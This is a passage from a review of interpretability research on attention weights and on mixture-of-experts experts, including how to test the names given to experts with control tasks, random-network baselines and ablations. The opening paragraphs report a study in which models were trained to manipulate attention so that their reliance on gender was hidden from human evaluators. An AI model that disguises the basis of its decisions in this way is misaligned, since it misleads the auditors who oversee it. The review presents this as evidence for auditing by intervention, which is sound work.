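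They also showed examples from the occupation models to three graduate students. With ordinary attention highlighted, the students thought that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions. With manipulated attention highlighted, they thought it had influenced none of them, although the models were about equally accurate and still used gender. The students rated the manipulated explanations almost as trustworthy as the ordinary ones (2.67 against 3.00 out of 4).

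Low attention on a word is poor evidence that the model ignores it. Even when a model isn't trained to hide which words it uses, its hidden states can carry information about neighbouring words and its vectors vary in length, so a word with low attention can still affect the output. An auditor who wants to know whether a classifier uses gender should change the gender words in the input and see whether the predictions change.

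### Weight times vector length

As with the two experts that processed "stent", a large attention weight can go with a small contribution. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) therefore also takes into account the length of the vector that the weight multiplies. Its *norm-based analysis* measures token $j$'s contribution to a head's output for position $i$ as $\alpha_{ij}\lVert f(x_j)\rVert$, where $f(x_j)$ is the token's value vector transformed by the head's output matrix.

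Suppose a head draws on two tokens. The first has a weight of 0.9 and the transformed vector (1, 0), and the second has a weight of 0.1 and the vector (0, 20). Their contributions have lengths of 0.9 and 2.0, so the second token supplies more than twice as much of the output as the first, despite its lower weight. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) uses similar numbers to argue that many published interpretations of attention are inaccurate because they leave out these lengths.

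Kobayashi and colleagues applied the analysis to BERT on 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. The marker that separates two passages gets very large weights, but its vectors tend to be short where its weights are large (rank correlation −0.69). It therefore contributes little, which agrees with the evidence from gradients and effective attention. For ordinary words, weight and length were almost unrelated (−0.06). Rarer words had longer vectors (0.75) but not noticeably larger weights (0.06). Common words thus contribute less in BERT because their vectors are shorter, which a map of attention weights cannot show. In a German-to-English translation model, weight times length also matched words with their translations more accurately than weight alone.

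This corrects the calculation within one head, but it doesn't show how the rest of the network uses the result. If the later layers depend only on the first coordinate in the two-token example, the second token has no effect on the output even though its contribution is larger. Contributions from different tokens or heads can also cancel. Each hidden state may combine information from several words, so the method measures the contributions of positions in the text, not of the original words.

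### Tests on large language models

Most models in the 2019 experiments had one attention layer, so each word had one weight or a few. A large language model has many heads and layers, so researchers have to choose how to combine their weights. They usually average them.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, learned the combination from experiments instead. Their method, AT2, gives a passage $s$ in the input the score

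$$\tau_s = \sum_{\ell, h} \theta_{\ell h} A_{\ell h}(s),$$

where $A_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to the passage while the model writes its answer, and $\theta_{\ell h}$ says how far to trust that head. To learn these coefficients, they hid random halves of the input from the model and recorded how the probability of its answer changed. They did this 32 times for each of 2,000 examples, at a cost of about 64,000 runs of the model. After that, scoring a new answer takes less than half the time of a single run.

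Hiding random halves can detect the effect of redundant passages, which removing one passage at a time misses. If two passages state the same fact and either is enough, removing one changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives both a score of zero. When each passage is hidden with a probability of one half, both are missing in a quarter of the runs, and the answer fails in those. The answer always survives when the first passage is visible but only half the time when it is hidden, so the passage gets credit for the difference.

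"Learning to Attribute with Attention" tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, which answered questions and summarised articles, and on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. AT2 predicted the effect of hiding text about as well as methods that run many removal experiments for every new answer, and better than average attention and a gradient method. Average attention did quite badly on Phi-3.5-mini, and the heads differed widely. When Phi answered a question about the shortest field goal in an American football game, one head attended to the distances of the field goals while others attended to unrelated words.

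Attention weights therefore contain information about what the model's output depends on, but researchers have to find out by experiment which heads to trust. The comparison with gradients is slightly unfair, because AT2 had learned to predict the effects of the same kind of removal used to test it, and the gradient method was a simple one.

Without this kind of training, neither attention nor gradients is consistently better at identifying influential words. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, deleted words in order of importance, 5% at a time, and recorded how often the model's answer changed. The table shows the average over all steps, so a higher number means a ranking found influential words sooner. IMDb and SST2 contain film reviews, and BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions about a passage. The attention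 weights come from the last layer only. Value zeroing is a removal method that zeroes each token's representation in turn.

| Ranking | Llama 8B: IMDb | SST2 | BoolQ | Mistral 7B: IMDb | SST2 | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.257 | 0.331 | 0.239 | 0.272 | 0.355 | 0.278 |
| Gradient | 0.168 | 0.274 | 0.296 | 0.190 | 0.283 | 0.306 |
| Gradient times input | 0.193 | 0.306 | 0.296 | 0.195 | 0.284 | 0.302 |
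| Value zeroing | 0.262 | 0.346 | 0.249 | 0.242 | 0.349 | 0.258 |
| Random | 0.177 | 0.287 | 0.229 | 0.189 | 0.290 | 0.234 |

Attention beat both gradient methods on film reviews, where plain gradients did no better than a random order. On BoolQ, gradients did better than attention, which for Llama was only slightly better than random. Attention and gradients ranked the same way when words were added back in order of importance, but gradients then beat the random order on every task. One possible reason for the BoolQ result is that earlier layers had moved the relevant information to other positions, so the last layer's attention weights no longer showed which words it came from.

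The ranking of methods can also depend on how the test is scored. One existing test randomly keeps words with a probability equal to their importance score, then measures how well the model's output is preserved. On IMDb, random scores beat attention by 0.132 to 0.052, but they also kept about 80 words on average, compared with 17 for attention. Huang and Chan therefore rescale the scores so that every method keeps the same expected number of words. With this change, attention was the best method on average for a 70-billion-parameter Llama. In the companion test, which removes the important words, attention came second and random scores beat three of the four gradient methods.

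Gradients are also an imperfect standard for judging attention. *Integrated gradients*, a widely used method, adds up gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports that this works poorly in language models because the nearly empty inputs along the path are unlike any real text. Attention sinks then dominate, and the first few tokens get most of the credit. Relevance propagation, another method, passes credit backwards through the network layer by layer. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) notes that its results can depend on how the operations are grouped, even if the function stays the same. Low agreement between attention and one of these measures is therefore not enough to show that attention is wrong.

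Removal experiments are the most direct evidence of what an output depends on, but they are slow. Value zeroing took 45 seconds per IMDb review on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, compared with 0.3 seconds for attention. Recent work therefore often uses attention to predict the results of removal. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) does this for regions of an image, with one attention score for every head and layer. *Jevidence* (2026) trains a similar method on leave-one-out results to find the parts of a document that a decision depends on. It also describes a limitation in Qwen models, where a token hidden from the ordinary attention layers can still influence the output because other layers use linear attention, which has no separate weights to read or block.

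In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) raised the attention weights of function words and punctuation, such as "the", "of" and commas, instead of removing tokens. They first found that adding commas at likely clause boundaries improved the models' predictions 40 to 80 tokens later, so these tokens seemed to matter. They then added a constant to the attention scores of all such tokens, which raised their average weight by 16 to 24%. This had no effect on GPT-2 or a LLaMA model with 1 billion parameters and may have harmed one with 3 billion. In a fourth model, gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

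They conclude that function words contribute through what their hidden states compute rather than through the attention they receive. This conclusion is too strong, because in a transformer a token's hidden state can reach other positions only through attention. The experiment suggests that putting more attention on a useful token does not necessarily make it more useful. Even this is tentative, since the average weight on a token rose only from about 1.1% to 1.3 or 1.4%. They confirmed the increase only for tokens five positions away, and the LLaMA results come from two seeds each.

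### What a weight can support

A large attention weight on a word makes it reasonable to test the word by removing it, but the weight doesn't establish that the output depended on the word, and a small weight doesn't rule that out. These conclusions hold for both the small models of 2019 and recent language models, although attention is more reliable where hidden states have not yet mixed information from several words. If researchers have calibrated a model's attention heads against removal experiments, as in AT2, a score combining the heads' attention weights can support a claim about which words the model relied on for similar inputs, without a new experiment each time.

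The claim should also say what the researcher removed. Deleting a word lets the model redistribute its attention, so the experiment shows how the model performs without the word. Huang and Chan also ran a version that keeps all attention weights at their full-text values, which shows how much the word's content contributed through those weights. In that version, several other methods consistently outperformed raw attention. A word can matter in one experiment and not in the other, for example if the model can find the same information elsewhere in the text after the word is deleted.

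Even a faithful explanation of a model doesn't show whether the patterns it relies on hold in the world. In the occupation task, Pruthi and colleagues kept only a tenth of the female surgeons and a tenth of the male physicians so that models would learn to use gender. A removal experiment on such a model would correctly show that it relies on gender. But the learned association is far stronger than the one in the original biographies, and it doesn't explain why more surgeons are men.

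## Naming what an expert specialises in

An attention weight belongs to a word that a reader can see, but an expert is identified only by a number. Anyone who wants to call it "the medical expert" first has to work out what it specialises in.

The simplest way to name what an expert specialises in is to run labelled text through the model and count how many tokens from each subject reach each expert. This can only produce names that were among the labels, so text sorted into law, medicine and code will never reveal an expert for closing brackets. Another way is to list the tokens or passages that an expert receives most often, or with the largest weights, and look for what they have in common. This can turn up unexpected patterns, but the top ten tokens may be a small part of what the expert receives. More recently, researchers have given such passages to a language model, which writes a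 description. A second language model then tests the description by using it to predict which new passages the expert will receive.

### Three reports from 2024

*Mixtral of Experts* (2024) describes Mixtral, an open model with eight experts per layer, two of which process each token. Its developers counted which experts received tokens from different parts of the Pile, a large public text collection, in the first, middle and last layers. Physics and mathematics papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers had very similar distributions. The only exception was a set of computer-generated mathematics problems, which differed slightly. The routing seemed to follow syntax more closely, since indentation in code always went to the same experts, and the word "self" in Python often did. Neighbouring tokens also tended to share an expert. In the middle layer, the first-choice expert stayed the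 same from one token to the next 24 to 28% of the time, compared with the 12.5% expected by chance.

*OpenMoE* (2024), which describes a family of models with 32 experts per layer, also found little specialisation by subject. Routing did differ between natural languages. When the same talks were translated into several languages, text in both simplified and traditional Chinese went more often to experts 5 and 16, while text in both Japanese and Korean went more often to expert 14. The strongest pattern was by individual token. The word ending "ed" went to the same few experts whether it came from "preferred" or "led", and the tokens one expert received most often included "can", "will" and "would".

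Expert 21 had looked like a specialist in code and mathematics because it received much of both, but its top tokens were "=", "and" and the line break, which are common in both subjects. Someone who had only counted tokens by subject could easily have misnamed it.

Later that year, *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) reported "high specialization" in an open model with 64 experts per layer, eight of them active for each token. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick cite it as an example of a model that routes text from different domains to markedly different experts.

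### Why the reports differ

Mixtral may be unusual because of how its developers trained it. *OpenMoE* suggests that they probably started from a finished dense model and copied its single block to make the experts, which would leave the experts similar to one another. In support of this, DeepSeek-MoE, which was trained from scratch, had experts that specialised in particular tokens, as OpenMoE did, while Mixtral did not.

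Mixtral also has fewer and larger experts. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) compares routing on harmful and harmless requests. The differences were more spread out in Mixtral than in gpt-oss or OLMoE in every comparison except one, where OLMoE tied with it. The paper suggests that when a layer has only eight experts, each has to do many things. Mixtral differs from the other models in both its starting point and its number of experts, so we can't tell from these comparisons which matters more.

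Whether experts specialise by topic can also depend on the unit of routing. *Towards an empirical understanding of MoE design choices* (2024) found weak topic specialisation when routers sent whole sequences to the same experts, but not when they chose experts token by token. Mixtral, OpenMoE and OLMoE all route token by token, so the unit of routing doesn't explain the differences between them. The amount of text pooled for load balancing might explain them, since it can determine whether experts specialise by topic.

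Part of the conflict may come from how people summarise the counts. *RouterInterp* repeats the Mixtral analysis on gpt-oss-20b with about 10 million tokens from 16 parts of the Pile. It divides each source's share of an expert's tokens by that source's share of the corpus. Some experts received several times the expected amount of computer code or scientific papers, but most ratios were close to 1 or below it. People could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model depending on whether they report a few striking experts or the whole distribution.

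### Similar hidden states and similar routes

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick derive their result that similar hidden states get similar scores from a bound. Let $P$ be the router's matrix and let $\Pi$ project hidden states onto the few directions in which they vary most. For any two tokens,

$$\lVert P h_i - P h_j \rVert \;\le\; \lVert P\Pi \rVert \, \lVert \Pi (h_i - h_j) \rVert \;+\; \lVert P (I-\Pi)(h_i - h_j) \rVert .$$

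The left side is the difference between the two tokens' expert scores. The last term is small because hidden states vary little outside the main directions. If the two tokens' hidden states are close in the main directions, the first term on the right is also small, so the scores must be close. The tokens will go to the same experts unless some experts' scores are nearly tied.

The bound does not constrain the scores of hidden states that are far apart. In five models, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that some such pairs had similar scores and others had different ones. An expert can therefore receive two groups of tokens that have nothing in common except their scores.

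They also describe three cases in which routing does not follow the subject as one might expect. In the first, they ran three mixture-of-experts models on solutions that 60 language models had written to 30 problems from HMMT, a mathematics competition. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that handled 80% of the routing. They measured the overlap between two sets as the number of shared experts divided by the number of distinct experts in the two sets combined. The sets for different language models' solutions to the same problem overlapped by about 60%. This was no more than the overlap between one language model's solutions to different problems, and far less than the overlap between its repeated solutions to the same problem.

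The 60% figure means little by itself. If the load were perfectly even, 80% of the routing would require 80% of the experts, and two random sets of that size would overlap by about 67%. Comparing the conditions is more informative, and suggests that the way a model writes affects routing about as much as the problem it is solving. Every text was competition mathematics, so this doesn't rule out experts that are used more for mathematics than for law.

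In the second case, Ling-mini used nearly identical experts for pairs of related prompts, such as requests for the same explanation in plain and in mathematical language. Once the model began to answer, its experts remained similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others, and the routing on the prompts did not predict which. A name based only on prompts may therefore not describe what an expert does when the model generates text.

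In the third case, gpt-oss-20b routed a difficult exam question and an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon to the same experts in its late layers. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, choosing those used most on a single handwritten paragraph. Prediction loss rose by less than 10% on prompts from four topics, but rose substantially on text that included answers. They suspect that late layers prepare the opening of the model's answer, which is the same for many prompts. In line with this, removing the chat format reduced the effect, and a comparable model that does not write out its reasoning didn't show it.

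### A standing committee

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, report that a few experts dominate in every subject. They grouped the 57 subjects of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, into nine domains, and ranked the experts in a layer by average router weight for each domain. A *standing committee* is the group of experts that rank near the top in more than 80% of the domains and best combine high rank with stable rank. Committees in OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B had one to five members. The most dominant committee, four experts in layer 19 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, received 70.5% of the router weight.

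Equal weighting among a fixed set of experts would give a similar figure. DeepSeek-V2-Lite picks six of its 64 routed experts for each token. If it picked the same six for every question and weighted them equally, any four of them would hold 67% of the weight. Under the same assumptions, two of OLMoE's eight active experts would hold 25%, and the committee of two in its layer 8 held 29.7%. So the main finding is that questions from different domains use the same experts, and the committee members receive only slightly more weight than an equal share.

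This is probably because Wang, Xu and colleagues recorded the routing only at the last token of each question, unless they stated otherwise. Multiple-choice prompts usually end with the same few words, after which the model has to give a letter. The hidden states at that point are probably similar for law and chemistry questions, and similar hidden states get similar routes. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick also suggest that the committees reflect information shared by the hidden states, perhaps because the questions have the same structure.

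Wang, Xu and colleagues repeated the analysis with DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 1,000 web texts in ten languages and again found small committees, but mostly of different experts. In six of the 14 layers they list, the committee shared no members with the one from the multiple-choice questions, and in the other eight it shared exactly one. Random committees of the same sizes would share about one member across all 14 layers, so eight is well above chance. There seems to be some common core, but most of a committee's membership depends on the text.

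Tokens such as "the", "in", "which" and "suppose" went to the same committee members across domains, while chemical symbols and financial terms were scattered over many experts. Removing a committee from a single layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite reduced correct answers from 39% to between 3% and 12% in the three layers the paper highlights. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the model had apparently lost the ability to answer in the required form, and the drop is weak evidence about what knowledge the committee holds. The paper did not compare this with removing other experts.

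### Many topics in one expert

A layer has far fewer experts than text has topics, so each expert handles several. *RouterInterp* examines whether the topics that share an expert are related, as anatomy and surgery are. It uses *sparse autoencoders*, networks that represent a hidden state as a few active features out of tens of thousands. A feature might respond to names of diseases.

For each expert, they found the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it. A language model described each feature, and they sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. If an expert covered one narrow domain, its 20 features would fall into one cluster. If the features were random, they would fall into about 16.6 of 50 equal clusters:

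$$50\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^{20}\right) \approx 16.6 .$$

The averages were 11.3 in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE. One expert combined instructions for C compilers with herbs and spices, and another combined medical conditions with electronic components.

Both reference values are approximate. A broad subject such as medicine might cover several of the 50 clusters, so a real medical expert could score 4 or 5, though 11 clusters are still hard to explain with a single subject. If the clusters differ in size, random features would fall into fewer than 16.6 of them, putting the observed values even closer to chance.

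The paper proposes two explanations. Topics that rarely occur together, such as herbs and compiler instructions, can share an expert's parameters with little interference. Load balancing over small batches also splits subjects across experts, so each expert gets pieces of many subjects.

If an expert has many topics, its description should list them. A language model wrote each description from examples of up to 45 features per expert, including cases where the feature was active but the router chose other experts. Each description was then tested on 100 new passages, 15 of which used the expert. The average F1 score was 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 for OLMoE, compared with 0.30 and 0.34 for a list of the 100 tokens most often associated with each expert. Always predicting that the expert was active would score 0.26.

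These descriptions are better than earlier ones but still unreliable. For gpt-oss-20b, predictions that an expert was active were right only about 47% of the time and identified 64% of the passages that used it. In one layer of the same model, features that hadn't been translated into words predicted routing with an F1 of 0.73. That result came from a different test, but it suggests that much of the error arises in putting the pattern into words.

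### Narrow jobs

*The Expert Strikes Back* is more optimistic, and argues that most experts have one narrow job that a sentence can describe. The researchers measured how much an expert changed the hidden state in each passage by multiplying its router weight by the length of its output vector. A language model then wrote a one-sentence label for the expert, based on the 20 passages with the largest changes and the words that the expert made more likely.

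One expert in layer 1 of OLMoE helped complete chemical names after endings such as "-amine". Another, in layer 4, processed mostly patents and legal documents. An expert in layer 44 of Qwen3-30B-A3B responded to mentions of the provinces, counties and districts of Iran.

A second language model was then given each expert's label and judged which of 20 passages used that expert. Most labels had an F1 above 0.8, but half the passages used the expert, so always answering "yes" would score 0.67. The positive passages were also ones where the expert was highly active, which are the easiest to recognise. In *RouterInterp*'s harder test, labels made by this method scored 0.38 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 for OLMoE, where the simple list of tokens scored higher. The labels for 19% of OLMoE's experts were so narrow that they scored zero.

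*The Expert Strikes Back* also tests the labels of 30 OLMoE experts on new sentences written to fit them. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for example, an expert for set phrases should become active at the second "the" and make "room" more likely. In most cases, the expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the target word. However, OLMoE uses only eight experts per token, so ranking in the top eight shows little more than that the router chose the expert. This is still useful evidence, because the router would choose an arbitrary expert only one time in eight. On sentences written for other experts, the router left the expert out in 80% of cases, close to the 87.5% expected by chance.

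To test whether experts have narrow jobs or cover broad subjects, they grouped the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and measured how far each expert's words differed from the layer's average. In late layers, the difference was much larger with 5,000 clusters than with 10, which they take as evidence for narrow jobs. But finer clusters tend to raise this score for any expert, because merging clusters can hide differences but not create them. An expert that handles twenty unrelated narrow topics would also score high with 5,000 clusters and low with 10. The result is therefore evidence against experts specialising in a single broad subject, but it doesn't show that each expert has only one job.

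### Paths through several layers

Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, accept that single experts handle unrelated things and instead study the sequence of experts that a token is routed through. They traced colons through the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B and found visibly different paths for colons in Python type annotations, colons that introduce a list or explanation, and colons in times such as 10:30.

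They then recorded the top expert in each of nine middle layers of gpt-oss-20b for about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish, and grouped tokens with identical paths. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words with the same meaning. Another contained "cholesterol", "sugar", the Chinese for blood lipids and the Spanish for fat.

With 32 experts in each of nine layers, there are about 35 trillion possible paths. Tokens that share a path were sent to the same expert at all nine layers, so it would be surprising if they had nothing in common. A comparison by Ye and colleagues helps to separate this effect from something specific to routing. They split each hidden state into the part that affects the router's scores and the part that does not, then grouped tokens by each part and by the whole hidden state, using 32 clusters per layer. At least 95% of the groups made sense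 in all three versions. But ten tokens sampled from a group included 4.3 different tokens on average when the grouping used the part that affects the scores, compared with 1.1 for the other part and 1.4 for the whole hidden state. So grouping by the part that the router uses brings together different words with related meanings, while grouping by the other part mostly collects copies of the same word.

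*Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) provides some independent support. It reports paths that mostly carried punctuation, people's names, verbs of speech or expressions of time. These paths appeared both in the paper's own design, which makes neighbouring layers route alike, and in models with ordinary routing.

### The same counts under two measures

These studies use "specialisation" to mean different things. Suppose a layer has four experts and sends each token to one of them. A researcher runs 1,000 tokens from each of three subjects through it and gets these counts.

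| | Medicine | Law | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Expert 2 | 360 | 20 | 20 |
| Expert 3 | 20 | 360 | 20 |
| Expert 4 | 20 | 20 | 360 |

Expert 1 receives 60% of the tokens from every subject, so the layer doesn't specialise if we measure which expert each subject uses most, a measure similar to the one for standing committees. But three of the four experts are specialists if we measure which subjects each expert's tokens come from. Medical text makes up 90% of expert 2's tokens, compared with 33% of the corpus, and experts 3 and 4 favour law and code just as strongly.

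Different labels could change the result again. If expert 1's tokens were all articles, prepositions and commas, it would specialise by grammar, though not by subject. If expert 2's 360 medical tokens were all names of drugs, "medicine" would be too broad a name for its specialism, even though the count supports that name.

### Which disagreements remain

A single layer can therefore contain both standing committees and specialists. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick's bound is also compatible with all the other findings, because it applies to any linear router, whatever its experts do.

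Studies disagree about whether routers respond to a word itself or to its use in context. *OpenMoE* reports that context hardly matters, but the colon's paths depend on it. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that the first layer of gpt-oss-20b sent "apple" to similar experts in everyday text and in code, while later layers sent it to less similar ones. They attribute the OpenMoE result to insufficient training. That explanation is doubtful, because OpenMoE's routing settled very early and hardly changed afterwards, even when the developers changed the data and the training objective. The models may differ, and no one has varied the possible causes one at a time.

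The other real disagreement is whether one short description can cover an expert. *The Expert Strikes Back* and *RouterInterp* give opposite answers for the same model, OLMoE. The first describes the tokens on which an expert contributes most, while the second describes all the tokens the router sends to it. Both could be right if an expert receives many kinds of token but changes the hidden state strongly for only one of them. Testing each description on all of an expert's tokens, weighted by how much the expert contributes to each, would help settle this.

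Whether to describe experts or paths depends partly on what the description is for. A path can explain how the model treats one use of a word, but it covers only a small part of what each expert along it does. Someone who plans to remove or retrain an expert needs to know everything that passes through it.

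## Testing an expert's name with controls and interventions

Showing that routing predicts a text's subject is weak evidence for a name such as "the medical expert." A small classifier may be able to tell from the experts a token is routed to whether the token came from a medical text, but the same is true of many other labels.

Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, recorded only which experts gpt-oss-20b chose, four of 32 in each of 24 layers. From these choices alone, a decoder trained on 100 million tokens recovered 91.2% of the tokens in 32-token passages. A simpler decoder that saw the choices for one token at a time recovered 63.1%. Anyone who can reconstruct the text can also work out its subject, its language and which words contain the letter "e", so decoding a property from expert choices does not show that the model has experts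 for that property.

### Probes and control tasks

Researchers had already met this problem with hidden states. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the hidden states of a frozen network. A high score may mean that the hidden states represent parts of speech in a form that is easy to read, or that the probe uses them only to recognise each word and then relies on what it memorised about that word in training.

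To tell these apart, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave probes a second task with random answers. They drew one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random for every word in the vocabulary and used it wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising words and memorising their tags. The difference between the two scores is the probe's *selectivity*:

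$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

On the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced accuracy on the real tags. Judged by that accuracy alone, all three probes would have seemed equally good evidence.

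Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes on ELMo's second layer were 96.6% accurate, slightly less than those on its first, but they were more selective (31.4 points). Probes on an untrained network that processed the same word vectors reached 96.3%, so accuracy alone would suggest that the second layer had learned almost nothing about grammar. However, the selectivity of the probes on the untrained network was only 20.6 points, which suggests that they relied more on recognising words.

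### Objections to selectivity

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need a baseline but criticises the control task. In real text, "love" can be a noun or a verb, while in the control task it always has the same tag. The best strategy for the control task is to memorise each word's tag and guess the most common tag for unfamiliar words. The two tasks therefore reward different abilities, which makes the difference between their scores hard to interpret.

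As Hewitt and Liang note, if hidden states preserve the whole text, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them. It is therefore more useful to ask how much effort it takes to extract a property than whether the states "contain" it. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures this effort by replacing accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. If two probes both reach 97% accuracy but one needs 400 examples and the other 40,000, the labels take more bits to send with the second.

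*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case in which selectivity was misleading. Its probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That gap would have made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other evidence pointed the opposite way. The control task assumes that hidden states can't help with random tags. But the tags depend on the word, so hidden states that make the word easy to recognise account for some of the control score. Researchers still use the measure, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, presents it as the standard check on a probe.

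### Selectivity of a routing probe

The same check works for routing. Suppose a probe predicts whether a token came from a medical text based on which experts processed it. Half the tokens did, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. For the control task, the researcher tosses a coin to choose a label for each word in the vocabulary, then gives every occurrence of that word the same label.

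| What the probe sees (invented numbers) | Medical or not | Random label | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts chosen in all 24 layers | 94% | 89% | 5 points |
| Experts chosen in one layer | 85% | 61% | 24 points |
| Experts that an untrained router would choose in that layer | 82% | 60% | 22 points |

The probe is most accurate when it uses the router's choices in all 24 layers, but this result is the weakest evidence because those choices identify words so well that the probe can learn almost any labelling. The choices in one layer are more selective. But a random router applied to the same hidden states does nearly as well, so most of the separation was already in the hidden states, and training the router added about three points.

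Even a very selective probe would not establish that expert 121 is the medical expert, because the probe may combine weak signals from dozens of experts. *RouterInterp* tests an expert's name more directly, by using the expert's description to predict which tokens are routed to it.

### Networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "brain activity" that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. They had deliberately left out a standard correction for testing many brain regions at once. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from neural networks with random parameters, in which many interpretability methods also find plausible structure. It recommends running the same analysis on many random networks and calculating

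$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as high}}{1 + \text{number of random networks tested}}.$$

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

The paper applied this test to probes on BERT. Probes for whether a film review was positive beat guessing on every layer of the trained model, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random versions of the model at any layer. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed. The other layers may still contain grammatical information, because the test measures only what training added. Even a random network keeps different words apart, and many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe on a random network can often identify it.

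A similar test used place names and Pythia-160m, a small language model. A linear probe on the model's word vectors, before any layer had processed them, explained about 45% of the variation in the places' coordinates. Passing the vectors through random layers reduced this to about 38%, and trained layers did somewhat better than random ones. Much of the location information that a probe finds in a deep layer was therefore already in the word vectors.

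Descriptions written by language models have the same weakness. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on trained and randomised versions of Pythia models. They scored a language model's descriptions of the autoencoders' features by how well they predicted the features' activity. *RouterInterp* uses sparse autoencoders to describe experts and scores the descriptions in a similar way. In many settings, descriptions scored about as well for the randomised models as for the trained ones, especially among the larger models. Scores fell to near chance only when every occurrence of a word received a new random vector.

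However, the features in the random models responded to one or a few particular tokens at every depth, while those in the trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers. A good score for an expert's description may likewise mean only that the expert receives certain words. Running the whole naming procedure on an untrained mixture of experts would show how high such scores can get without learning.

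### Removing a property

Elazar and colleagues proposed *amnesic probing* in 2021 to test whether a model uses what a probe finds, which a comparison with random networks doesn't show. The researcher removes a property from the hidden states and checks whether the model's output changes. For example, a researcher can delete the directions that let a linear classifier distinguish nouns from verbs. If the model predicts text as well as before, its predictions didn't depend on that information in that form. Deleting directions also removes anything else they encode, so the researcher should compare the result with deleting the same number of random directions.

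Routers allow a more precise intervention, because a researcher can edit the copy of the hidden state that the router reads without changing the experts' input. If deleting information from that copy stops medical tokens from going to expert 121, the router was using that information. Finding out what the expert does with those tokens requires a separate intervention on the expert.

### Removing an expert

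A researcher can remove an expert in two ways. Setting its output to zero shows how much it was contributing. Preventing the router from selecting it brings in the next-best expert instead, which shows how hard the removed expert is to replace.

Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, zeroed single experts at single tokens in OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They ranked the active experts by four statistics that engineers use to decide which experts to delete, such as how often the router chooses an expert and the average weight it gives that expert. They compared the effects of removing the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked experts. Across 60 combinations of model, layer and statistic, no statistic reliably predicted which removal would do more harm. Even an expert's weight on the token where it was removed predicted this in only one of 15 layers,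 the last layer of OLMoE.

Redundancy explains much of this. In the early and middle layers of OLMoE that the study tested, removing seven of a token's eight experts raised the loss by less than 0.083 on average, or at most 9% in perplexity. In the last layer, it raised the loss by 0.431, or 54% in perplexity. With 200 tokens per comparison, the study could have missed small effects. Still, an expert can be active in most of these layers without the prediction depending much on it.

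Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, tested names for groups of experts in Command A+, an open model with 218 billion parameters. Before blocking any experts, they chose six groups of 16 that the router favoured for Arabic, Spanish, Chinese, mathematics, code or general knowledge. They accepted a group's name if blocking the group harmed performance on its own subject more than blocking random groups of 16 did, and harmed performance on related subjects at most a third as much.

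Only the Arabic group clearly passed. Forbidding it raised the loss on Arabic Wikipedia by 1.80, a sixfold increase in perplexity, while the threshold based on random groups was 0.64. The largest increase for another language was 0.43, for English. Forbidding the Spanish group raised the loss by 1.29 on Spanish and 0.43 on Arabic, so it barely passed, and it failed a repeat of the test at higher numerical precision. The verdict on a name can also depend on how one measures the damage. Forbidding the code group made code harder to predict but had no effect on the share of 60 programming problems that the model solved.

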